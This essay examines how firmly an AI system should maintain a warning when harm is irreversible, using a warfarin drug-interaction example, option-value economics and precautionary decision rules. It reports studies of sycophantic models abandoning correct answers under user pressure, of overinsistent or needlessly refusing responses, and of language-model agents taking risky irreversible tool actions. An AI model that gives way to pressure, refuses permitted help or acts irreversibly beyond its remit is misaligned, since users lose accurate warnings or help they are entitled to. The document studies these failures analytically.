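# Should an AI press a warning harder when the harm cannot be undone?

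## What it means to press a warning, and what makes a harm irreversible

When an AI system warns a user, the user sometimes dismisses the warning. The system can then drop the subject, repeat the warning, or withhold help until someone has checked. People who study chatbots have mostly worried about systems that give in too easily, a fault they call sycophancy. Hospitals have long had the opposite problem, with prescribing software that raises so many alerts that doctors stop reading them. Perhaps an AI could avoid both faults by pressing harder when a mistake would be permanent and letting go sooner when the person could soon correct it. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued about permanent harms since at least the 1970s, mostly over forests and climate, and they disagree on how much permanence should count.

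### A warning about two drugs

Suppose a person takes warfarin, a blood thinner that protects against clots and strokes, and a doctor prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (also called cotrimoxazole) for a urinary infection. The person asks an AI system to draw up a timetable for all the tablets. The AI warns that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The person replies that the doctor knows and that it's fine.

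Warfarin blocks an enzyme that activates vitamin K, which the body needs to make four of its clotting factors. The gap between too little warfarin and too much is narrow, so patients have regular blood tests to measure their INR (international normalized ratio), which rises as the blood clots more slowly. The usual target is between 2 and 3. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the antibiotic probably raises the INR. It inhibits the liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, so more warfarin stays in the blood. It also kills gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, so the body has less of the vitamin.

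The best-known measurement of the danger comes from Ontario. In *Hemorrhage during warfarin therapy associated with cotrimoxazole*, Fischer and colleagues (2010) used ten years of health records to follow 134,637 warfarin patients aged 66 or older. They compared patients who went to hospital with bleeding in the upper gut with similar patients who did not. The bleeding patients were almost four times as likely to have received cotrimoxazole in the previous fourteen days (adjusted odds ratio 3.84, 95% confidence interval 2.33 to 6.33). An infection might itself make bleeding more likely, so the comparison with other antibiotics is more informative. The risk with cotrimoxazole was still nearly three times that with amoxicillin or ampicillin. Other studies that Vega and colleagues review found increases from about twofold to fivefold.

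These are relative figures. Only 2,151 of the Ontario patients, about 1.6%, had such a bleed over the decade, so most people who take the two drugs together for a week or two will not be harmed.

The person's reply that "the doctor knows" may also be true. Vega and colleagues recommend close monitoring and perhaps a lower dose of warfarin during the antibiotic course, while Fischer and colleagues recommend that doctors choose a different antibiotic where they can. If the doctor has cut the warfarin dose and booked a blood test for Thursday, the reply is a fair summary. But the person might say the same thing when the warfarin merely appears somewhere in the chart and the doctor hasn't dealt with the problem, so the AI can't tell from the reply which is the case.

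### The steps of firmness

*Firmness* is how far an AI goes to maintain a warning after the user objects. In the warfarin case, the AI could respond in roughly four ways, in rising order of firmness.

1. It lets the single warning stand and draws up the timetable.
2. It repeats the warning with the reason: this antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, and the effect builds over several days.
3. It asks for a specific check: has the clinic changed the warfarin dose, or arranged an INR test for this week?
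4. It declines to draw up the timetable until the person has called the clinic or a pharmacist.

Repeating the reason only adds words, though the person may not have heard them before. Asking for a check does more, because the answer can end the disagreement. If the person says that there is a test on Thursday, the AI knows enough to stop. Declining to help burdens the person whether or not the warning was needed. Hospital researchers have tried something similar to declining with this same pair of drugs, using a "hard stop", an alert that blocks an order until the prescriber obtains an override.

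Medicine has similar ladders for staff who disagree with each other. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches one called CUS. In AHRQ's *Tool: CUS*, a nurse first states a concern, then explains why the situation makes her uncomfortable, then says outright that there is a safety issue, and goes to a supervisor if nobody acknowledges it. AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* describes a method that began in airline cockpits. The challenger voices a concern at least twice, then takes stronger action if the outcome is still unacceptable. AHRQ advises teams to keep the rule for cases with a high risk of harm.

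The parallel is useful, but it fails at the highest steps of escalation. A nurse can call a supervisor, and the colleague she challenges is usually not the person at risk. A chatbot typically has nobody to call, and it is talking to the person whose body is at stake, who has a much stronger claim than a colleague to make the final decision. Beyond talking, it can do little except withhold its own help, which the person can often get elsewhere in a minute.

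All of this assumes that the person took in the first warning, which may not be true. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers gave seven language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) requests for study materials or academic papers that contained a false statement. The models objected in 65.3% of their responses, but responses averaged 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained the objection. The researchers then had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate false statements before and after reading such responses. Among the English and German speakers, only an explicit statement that the claim was wrong reliably shifted opinion, and even then fewer than half of their ratings marked the statement as inaccurate. Only affirmation followed by a hint of disagreement shifted the Chinese speakers' opinions.

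Those statements came from exam questions, and people may well read a warning about bleeding more carefully. Still, if an AI buries a warning in a friendly paragraph and later states it plainly, the plain statement arguably counts as the first warning rather than a repetition.

### Firmness, confidence and two ways to go wrong

*Confidence* is the probability that the AI gives to its warning being right. An AI that is more confident in a warning does not necessarily press it harder. It can be certain that a restaurant closes on Mondays and have no reason to mention it twice. It can also reasonably refuse to supply a recipe for a foraged mushroom when it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the mushroom is deadly.

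In the warfarin case, the word "right" covers two claims: that the drugs interact, and that this person is in danger that no one has planned for. The AI should be close to certain of the first and much less sure of the second, and the person's reply bears only on the second. So a good response to the objection might be to concede some confidence but stay firm, by saying that the doctor has quite possibly arranged for this and that it is still worth asking about the blood test. The AI should not claim more certainty than it has in order to sound firm.

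The distinction also affects how researchers test models. They usually challenge a model's answer and count how often it changes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count does not separate how far the challenge moves the model from how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. A model may therefore drop a warning because it yielded to pressure or because it only weakly favored the warning in the first place.

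An AI can mishandle an objection in two ways. *Wrongful capitulation* is dropping a correct warning because the user objected without offering new evidence or a better argument. *Wrongful insistence* is continuing to press a warning that is mistaken or no longer helps. For example, an AI that keeps warning about bleeding after the clinic has booked the test is wrongfully insisting, even though its pharmacology is correct.

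*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that captures much of both errors. The researchers asked four small open models a factual question, then sent a second message. If the first answer was correct, the message suggested a wrong one without evidence and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the message supplied a reference note with supporting evidence. The models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, depending on the model, and corrected only 54% to 64% of their wrong ones when given evidence. Training against one error often worsened the other. When the researchers trained one model to resist pressure and tested it on a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave way fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected itself on evidence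 fell by around 50.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct, so some of Opus 5's resistance consisted of keeping a wrong answer when offered the right one.

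Most models also shifted their answers nearly as much when a user merely reported what a lookup tool had returned as when the tool itself returned it. "The doctor knows", in the warfarin reply, is the same kind of second-hand report. It may well influence a model more than "I think it's fine" would, even though the person hasn't said what the doctor knows or has done.

### What "irreversible" means

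Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists reversibility among the factors to consider when weighing a possible harm. In this report, an *irreversible harm* is one that a person cannot undo, or can undo only with so much loss or delay that they cannot return to anything like their starting position.

The vagueness of "anything like" is hard to avoid. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. Nobody wants special precautions against losses like that, so people who worry about irreversible harm must have something narrower in mind, and Sunstein finds two such ideas.

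An act can be irreversible in the sense that it reduces flexibility, closing off choices that the person might want after learning more. If the warfarin patient waits a day before starting the antibiotic and calls the clinic, the patient can still decide tomorrow whether to take it. If the patient takes it and has a bleed in the brain, it will be too late to benefit from learning that the doctor had forgotten about the warfarin.

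The other is the loss of something unique. Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they mean that the loss is large and that nothing else, including any sum of money, is the same kind of thing. The same could be said of a person's life or power of speech. Sunstein's later article, *Irreversibility* (2010), extends both ideas to public health and medical practice.

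Loss of flexibility supports a premium, because it can be worth giving something up now to keep a choice open. Uniqueness, on Sunstein's account, is a reason not to treat the loss as a sum of money, but it doesn't recommend any particular policy. An AI that considers the warfarin patient's life irreplaceable still has to decide whether to mention the blood test once or three times.

Permanence alone gives little reason to press a warning harder. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special protection. The harm also has to be serious, and then its permanence makes it worse. Avoiding one permanent harm may also risk another, since an untreated infection can do lasting damage.

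### Degrees of reversibility

Sunstein suggests that reversibility is a continuum, and that the useful question is what it would take to undo the harm. Software engineers have recently had to divide that continuum into classes because they need rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort an agent's actions into five classes: actions with no effect, actions the agent can reverse exactly, actions it can compensate for at a bounded and known cost, actions that need a person or an outside process to repair, and actions that nobody can recall or compensate for. They treat reversibility as separate from severity and from the model's confidence, which seems right, since an action can be easy to compensate for and still do serious harm in the meantime.

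Even trained raters disagree about how reversible the same action is. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's proposals, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft, and 67 came out as harder to reverse. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the repair and whether outsiders would already have seen the result.

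Whether a harm can be undone depends on time as well as cost, because the chance to undo it often expires. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades a trade as partially reversible while it is still within its cancellation window. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. A payment can go from partially reversible to irreversible while its sender is asleep.

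A window for correcting an error helps only if someone notices the error before the window closes. The warfarin patient can't feel a rising INR. Schelleman and colleagues, whose results appear in the review by Vega and colleagues, tracked hospital admissions for gut bleeding by the number of days since the antibiotic began. The odds of admission were about one and a half times normal in the first five days, two and a half times normal from day six to day ten, and nearly back to normal after day fifteen. For several days, then, a cheap blood test could catch the problem, but without a test nothing would seem wrong.

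Reversing a cause is also different from reversing its effects. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how AI agents handle risk, separates the technical question of whether data can be restored from the practical question of whether the consequences can be undone. Similarly, doctors have well-established ways to reverse the action of warfarin, a blood thinner, in a bleeding patient, according to *Risk of Fatal Bleeding in Episodes of Major Bleeding* (Skaistis and Tagami, 2015). Yet in a pooled analysis of trials that *Treatment of venous thromboembolism* cites, 13.4% of major bleeds on blood thinners were fatal, as were 45.8% of those inside the skull.

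The harm from a dangerous drug combination is largely reversible at first, when a phone call or a blood test can put things right, but it can become irreversible with little sign along the way. A missed legal deadline does little harm if the court extends it, but can otherwise end the claim for good. A fraudulent transfer is easiest to stop in the first hours, and the money gets harder to recover as it moves on. Self-harm ranges from injuries that heal to death, which is completely irreversible.

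## The case from option value: a warning buys time to find out

When an act is irreversible in Sunstein's sense of reducing flexibility, economists can estimate the value of the choices it closes off. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more, for instance whether the doctor has planned for the warfarin patient's new antibiotic. Economists developed the method in the 1970s with forests in mind.

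### Wild land and irreversible development

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected to studies that treated the size of uncertain environmental damage as known. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of a damaging activity, which is a reason to restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible act too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

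Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain the reasoning with the example of a landowner deciding whether to develop a tract of wild land.

1. The owner can develop now or in a later period, but cannot reverse development.
2. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth later, either developed or wild. Call the unknown θ.
3. The owner will learn θ before the later period begins, whether or not the land is still wild.
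4. If the owner develops now, the total is B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]. That is today's benefit from development plus the average of whatever development turns out to be worth later.
5. If the owner waits, the total is B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]. That is today's benefit from wild land plus the average of the *better* of the two uses, since the owner will choose after learning θ.

An owner who has to settle everything today must pick one use and accept its average value. Waiting lets the owner pick the better use in each case, and the average of those picks can never be lower than the best single average (this is Jensen's inequality). The difference between the two averages is the option value. The argument holds even for an owner who cares only about averages and not about risk.

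Fisher and Hanemann illustrate option value with a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike farmed corn, it grows back every year, so breeders might one day use it to develop a cheaper crop. Using partly invented figures, Fisher and Hanemann put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion from preserving it. Even so, the chance to learn about the corn is worth $328 million, and the owner should not develop yet unless today's benefits from development exceed today's benefits from preservation by more than that. An owner who ignored the chance to learn would develop if today's benefits from development were greater by any amount.

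Michael Hanemann pointed out in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that the option value Arrow, Fisher and Henry had found is a conditional value of information, which people who invoke option value often miss. It measures how much the owner gains from learning *if the owner waits*. Sometimes developing at once is the right choice even though an answer is on its way. The information is then worth nothing to the owner, who will not use it, but the option value is still positive. A positive option value is therefore not enough to show that anyone should wait.

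### A call to the pharmacist

The same reasoning applies to the warfarin case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the antibiotic brings a benefit of 12 by curing the infection. There is a 10% chance that this patient is in danger that nobody has planned for, in which case taking the drug causes a permanent loss of 100. Calling the pharmacist establishes whether the patient is in that danger, but the time and delay count as a loss of 1. Never taking the drug has a value of 0.

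| What the patient does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug tonight | 12 − (0.1 × 100) | 2 |
| Calls, then takes the drug only if it is safe | (0.9 × 12) − 1 | 9.8 |
| Waits as long but learns nothing, then takes the drug | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Takes the drug tonight, in a world where the harm can be undone for 5 | (0.9 × 12) − (0.1 × 5) | 10.3 |

Taking the drug tonight has a positive expected value, but calling first is much better. Nine times in ten, the call changes nothing and the patient loses 1 by making it. One time in ten, the patient avoids a loss of 100 but gives up the drug's benefit of 12, for a net saving of 88. That averages 8.8 per call, well above the 1 lost by calling.

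In the last row, the patient can reverse the harm by stopping the drug, which means losing 5 and giving up the benefit. The call now saves only 5, one time in ten, for an average of 0.5. That is less than the patient loses by making the call, so the patient should start the tablets without calling and deal with any trouble when it comes. The probability of danger, the benefit and the loss from calling are the same as before, and only the loss from being wrong has changed. Permanence is already counted in the size of that loss, which is why some critics think that adding a further premium for it counts the same thing twice. The last row also assumes that the patient notices the trouble in time, which is optimistic for a drug whose effect on clotting nobody can feel.

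Judging by the Ontario figures, 10% is far too high an estimate of the chance of catastrophe from a week or two of these tablets. But calling is still the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 88, or about 1.1%. Even if the pharmacist caught only half of the dangerous cases, calling would be worth 5.4, compared with 2 for starting tonight, provided the pharmacist never raised a false alarm.

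Option value dominates here because asking takes little effort and the answer is nearly complete, but it doesn't always dominate. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, reviews the few attempts to measure it in real environmental decisions. In Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that quasi-option value justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, and found that the lost chance to learn more before deciding accounted for over three-quarters of what people would pay. With results that far apart, it seems unwise to assume that option value is large in any given case without estimating it.

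### Two quantities that share a name

Business economists developed a similar idea separately. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck considered a firm that could build a factory now, at a cost it could never recover, or wait a year and see whether the price of its product rose or fell. A firm that waits builds only if the price rises. The right to build is therefore like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm that builds today uses up that right, and Dixit and Pindyck argue that it should count the lost right among the costs of building, which means a factory can be profitable on average and still not be worth building yet.

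This differs from the quantity that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had found. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) presented a proof that the two were equivalent, but Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), building on a correction by Mensink and Requate (2005), shows that they are not. The warfarin example makes the difference easy to see.

In environmental economics, *quasi-option value* is the value of the information gained by postponing an irreversible act, given that the act is postponed. The patient gets 9.8 if they wait and learn, and 1 if they wait and learn nothing, so the quasi-option value is the difference, 8.8.

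The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the net gain from being able to postpone the decision. With the call available, the patient's best option is worth 9.8. If the choice were now or never, the best option would be taking the drug tonight, worth 2. The difference is 7.8, which is 1 less than 8.8 because it subtracts the patient's loss from the delay.

The distinction matters more when delay does more harm. Suppose the infection is getting worse, and waiting for the pharmacist does 10 units of harm rather than 1. Calling is then worth 0.8, which is less than the 2 from starting tonight, so the patient shouldn't wait. The quasi-option value is still 8.8, because the information would be just as useful to a patient who had already decided to wait for it, but the Dixit-Pindyck value has dropped to zero. If delay does more than 8.8 units of harm, even a perfect answer isn't worth waiting for. An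 AI that told this patient "there is still a lot to be learned by waiting" would be right about the quasi-option value but would be giving bad advice.

Traeger concludes that the Dixit-Pindyck value is more straightforward as a decision rule, while quasi-option value is more useful for understanding why the decision comes out as it does. The firmness of a warning should depend on the Dixit-Pindyck value, which is net of what is lost by waiting, because a warning that delays someone has to do enough good to make up for the delay.

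### What an AI should press for

The argument supports pressing for a check, but not for the AI's own conclusion. In the example, if the AI insists that the patient must not take the antibiotic and the patient obeys, the result is worth 0, which is worse than the 2 from ignoring the AI and starting tonight. The 9.8 comes entirely from finding out whether the drug is safe. Nine times in ten the patient learns that it is fine, and an AI that follows this reasoning should be content to turn out wrong in those cases.

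The option value argument favors the third step of firmness, asking for a specific check, over repeating the warning in stronger words. It can also support declining to draw up the timetable until the patient has called, but only if declining gets the patient to call. The patient can instead get a timetable elsewhere.

In the example, the case for a check grows with the AI's confidence in the danger only up to a point. The information is worth most when the chance of harm is 12%, because taking the drug and avoiding it are then equally good, and its value falls as the chance rises further. At 95%, the patient should avoid the drug without calling. The call would reveal a safe case only one time in twenty, so it is worth 0.6, which is less than the 1 given up to make it. An AI that is nearly certain of disaster therefore has to justify a firm warning by the harm itself rather than by option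 value.

The case also fails when delay will bring no new information. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if ignorance cannot be resolved. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, notes one exception, when the act itself may become more beneficial later. Outside that exception, an AI should be able to say what the user might learn, from whom and by when. If the drug combination is so rare that no one has studied it, the pharmacist may know no more than the AI does. If the pharmacist has already answered, a second request for the same check has almost no value, however serious the harm. And once the clinic has booked a blood test, the chance of unplanned danger might fall from 10% to below 1%, which is too low to justify the call.

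The wait also has to keep the decision open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should adopt AI, repeats a caution from Adner and Levinthal (2004) that not every decision made in stages is an option. The downside must be bounded, and a meaningful decision must remain at the end. If a patient promises to ring the pharmacist on Monday but takes the first tablet tonight, there is very little left to decide by the time of the call.

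Conversations also differ from these models in who makes the decision. The landowner in the economists' example decides whether to wait, but the AI can only make a call somewhat more likely. The value of pressing is therefore the value of the call multiplied by how much pressing raises the chance of it. If one more request would get one patient in ten to call, it is worth a tenth of 7.8, or 0.78, though all ten patients have to read it. I think anyone would agree that this justifies one more sentence, but it may not justify withholding help from all ten.

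### When coming information favors less caution

The prospect of learning, which has so far counted in favor of holding back, can also weaken the case for it. If someone will soon know more and can adjust then, there may be less need to be careful today.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a case in which people consume something that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on how much they have consumed in total. Scientists will report on the toxicity between an early period and a later one. The coming report gives people a reason to put off sacrifices until they know whether they need them, which Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act." But people who plan to respond to the report also expose themselves to more risk later, depending on what it contains, so they may want to prepare by consuming less now ("act then learn").

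Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues compare *risk aversion*, the dislike of uncertain outcomes, with *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. The coming report justifies cutting back early only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. In a standard family of models, where people's willingness to gamble a given percentage of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are, this requires relative risk aversion below 1. A person at exactly 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves their wealth. Most people would probably refuse that toss, which puts them above 1, so in this model the prospect of news should lead them to consume more of the suspect substance now.

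Larry Epstein published the general test behind this result in 1980. After an early choice *x*, a person can expect some best total, given what they believe by then. The test depends on how that total changes as *x* increases slightly. If this slope is a concave function of the beliefs (one that curves downward), better information lowers the best *x*, and if it is convex, better information raises it. This is because better information spreads beliefs out toward certainty one way or the other, and averaging a downward-curving function over a wider spread gives a lower number. Epstein's condition does not refer to irreversibility. The slope can be concave or convex, and whether a lower *x* is the cautious choice depends on what *x* is.

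One of Epstein's examples is a firm that must buy its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterward. The prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy either more machinery or less, which Epstein took as a failure of the rule that learning favors flexibility. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that which choice is more flexible depends on how easily workers can replace machines. If they can do so easily, a firm with few machines can still produce a wide range of output, but otherwise it needs more machines to have the same freedom. Measured that way, the firm moves toward flexibility in both cases. They also argue that Epstein's condition and the later ones, including that of Gollier and colleagues, are sufficient but not necessary, so the rule can hold even when the conditions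 fail.

Narain and colleagues concede two exceptions, which they consider rather special. One requires an oddly shaped benefit function. The other concerns people who strongly prefer even consumption from year to year. For them, knowing they will make better decisions later is like knowing they will be richer later, so they save less today, even though saving would keep their options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) keeps this second exception.

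The original result holds for all-or-nothing choices, so it still applies to the warfarin case as described, where the patient either starts the tablets or doesn't. It may not hold when the choice is a matter of degree. Someone who takes a large daily dose of a supplement and has a liver test next month is in much the same position as the consumers in the toxic-substance model. The coming test could be a reason to cut down now or a reason to carry on until then. An AI that tells this person "you'll know more in a month, so hold off" hasn't established which it is.

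Fisher and Hanemann's model also assumes that the answer arrives whether or not the owner acts, and this assumption seems more likely to cause trouble in practice. Sometimes a person can learn only by acting. For example, only a blood test during the course can fully show how strongly the antibiotic affects a particular patient's clotting, and the monitoring that Vega and colleagues recommend amounts to a supervised trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes the same point about firms, which learn little about their own use of a technology by watching it from outside, but can run a small pilot and keep the larger decision open. In such cases an AI should press for the blood test rather than for delay.

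### Whether expected-value reasoning leaves this out

Some recent writers on AI draw a drastic conclusion from the economists' argument. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, lists irreversibility among the features that make some computer work unsuitable for automation. Citing Arrow and Fisher, Li claims that standard expected-value optimization "will systematically underweight" quasi-option value because it treats a decision as a single calculation rather than a process that can develop over time. If Li is right, an AI that reasons from expected values would commit too early and could never be trusted to press for a check when it should.

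The pharmacist example is enough to test this. Every figure in the table is an expected value. If the patient considers only taking the drug (2) and never taking it (0), maximizing expected value means taking it, and Li's complaint is justified. If the patient also considers calling first (9.8), the same rule means calling, so the problem was the incomplete list of choices. The economists Li cites were maximizing expected benefits throughout, and the OECD chapter notes that its rule for waiting "is still based on expected values."

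Li has identified a real habit, though. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, "including the present author," replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages and so left out the chance to learn. An AI could easily do the same. (Li also argues that optimization is the wrong approach when losses are unbounded, but that is closer to the precautionary case for avoiding irreversible harm, which Sunstein discusses, than to anything about learning.)

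Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an agent weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the mental effort it demands of the user, in tasks that range from casual games to medical diagnosis. They object to the common alternative, in which an agent asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, because someone has to tune that level for each task. The objection also applies to warnings, since a fixed level would treat doubt about a restaurant's closing time the same as doubt about a drug combination.

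*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a formula that follows the same reasoning as the call to the pharmacist. The value of asking a question is the average value of the best action after each possible answer, minus both the value of the best action now and any loss from asking. That value cannot be positive if no answer would change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do or what its actions are worth. When an AI repeats a warning, "Are you sure?" usually fails this test because the user will say yes and the AI will learn nothing new, while "Has the clinic booked a blood test this week?" usually passes.

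Reversibility also appears in these designs under another name. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that end when the user is satisfied from tasks that end when the agent acts. A user can reject and correct a wrong action only in the first kind, and there the agent allows for that possibility when it decides whether to act or ask. One weakness is that the method estimates how likely a correction is from the agent's own uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently wrong will expect hardly any corrections.

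Most of this work also assumes that asking takes time and effort but does no other harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) challenges that assumption with test worlds in which looking at something can remove a later choice, so information sometimes has negative value. In ordinary life, a patient who calls a clinic run by their employer may reveal a condition they had kept private, and can't take that back. An AI that presses someone to check should consider whom it is sending them to.

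None of these designs shows that an ordinary chatbot weighs information properly when a user objects to a warning. *Seen Is Set in Stone* cites earlier findings by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that agents built on language models take risky, irreversible actions with their tools, which is consistent with Li's worry. And a correct formula doesn't help much if an objection distorts the number that goes into it. Suppose the patient says only that the doctor knows, and the AI, out of deference, lowers its estimate of the danger from 10% to 1%. The call now has a value of 0.88 against a burden of 1, so the AI draws up the timetable. Because the arithmetic is correct, the AI doesn't appear to have given way, but if the true chance was still 10%, the patient has lost a check with a net value of 7.8.

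## The case from precaution: guarding against the worst outcome

The argument for calling the pharmacist depended on having an estimate of the danger and someone who could improve it. An AI often has neither. A person on warfarin who asks for a timetable may not mention their dose, how well their kidneys work or what else they take, and any of these can change the danger a lot. And if nobody has studied the combination, waiting for an answer has no option value.

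The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules under which lack of certainty about a serious harm doesn't justify failing to protect against it. These rules don't require a probability, and some don't require any prospect of learning more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* separates three situations. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities. Under ignorance, they can't even list the outcomes. The arithmetic of the pharmacist's call applies under risk. An AI that knows about the warfarin interaction but nothing about the patient is closer to uncertainty, because the Ontario study gives an average for older patients and no figure for this one. If the patient takes medicines they haven't mentioned, the AI is also partly ignorant.

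### Weak and strong forms

Much of the support for the precautionary principle comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and got it too late to prevent severe damage. Under the best-known weak form of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage." This removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify what to do.

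The Wingspread Statement, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, treats this as an example of the strong form of the precautionary principle, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the expense is high. The strong form also applies to harms that are neither serious nor irreversible.

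Suppose the warfarin patient has said that the doctor knows and that it's fine, and the AI can't say how likely a bleed is. Under the weak form, this uncertainty is no reason to drop the warning. The AI could admit that it can't estimate the danger without knowing the patient's dose and kidney function, and add that the possible harm is serious enough to ask whether the clinic has booked a blood test. Under the strong form, the patient must show that the combination is safe, because the patient is the one proposing it, and the AI would decline to draw up the timetable until then. Hardly any patient could show this, even with a letter from the doctor, because no doctor can rule out a bleed.

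*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) reports that some critics find the weak form trivial, since nobody thinks that precautions require certainty. That may be true of regulators, but a chatbot that withdraws a warning as soon as the user gets it to admit some doubt makes the mistake that the Rio wording rules out.

A different proposal applies precaution to beliefs. The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted people to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones, and an AI following Jonas would overstate the patient's risk of a bleed. Harris and Holm, whose criticism the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, object that discounting evidence in one direction distorts people's picture of the world and may do more harm than good in the long run. When applied to warnings, the proposal also confuses how confident the AI should be that harm will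 occur with how firmly it should warn.

### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when they know the possible outcomes but not the odds, and two of them are candidates for a precautionary principle. *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst result is the least bad. *Minimax regret* means measuring how far each result falls short of the best the person could have had in the same circumstances, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The invented figures from the pharmacist example show how much the two rules differ if we now assume that nobody knows the chance of danger.

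| Choice | Result if the drug is safe for this patient | Result if it is dangerous | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug tonight | 12 | −88 | −88 | 88 |
| Never take it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Call, then take it only if it is safe | 11 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Under maximin, the patient should never take the antibiotic, because the worst result of calling the pharmacist is −1 and the worst result of refusing the drug is 0. The patient would give up a likely cure to avoid a phone call. Under minimax regret, which requires no probabilities, the patient should call, and that is the sensible answer.

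Philosophers disagree about which decision rule counts as precautionary. Hansson (1997) imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favors adding the chemical, because leaving the lake alone could mean missing the chance to save it. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome, a dead lake with poisoned water, can occur only if the chemical is added. Hansson thinks that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome and therefore prefers maximin. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

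Both rules ignore likelihood even when people have some idea of it. If the chance of danger were one in a thousand, minimax regret would still require the patient to call, although on these figures calling is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 88. Gardiner (2006) therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The conditions are that reliable probabilities are unavailable, the person cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

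The warfarin patient's case fails the second condition, since curing an infection is a substantial gain. But suppose the patient wants to add a herbal remedy for mild trouble sleeping. One of its ingredients is known to affect clotting, and nobody has tested the remedy with warfarin. Leaving it out sacrifices little, and taking it could cause a serious bleed. Precaution gives the AI a reason to advise against the remedy itself, even though nobody can supply the odds. Option value doesn't, because there is no answer to wait for.

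### Sunstein's two principles

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower principles in place of the general precautionary principle. Under one of them, the *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle*, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

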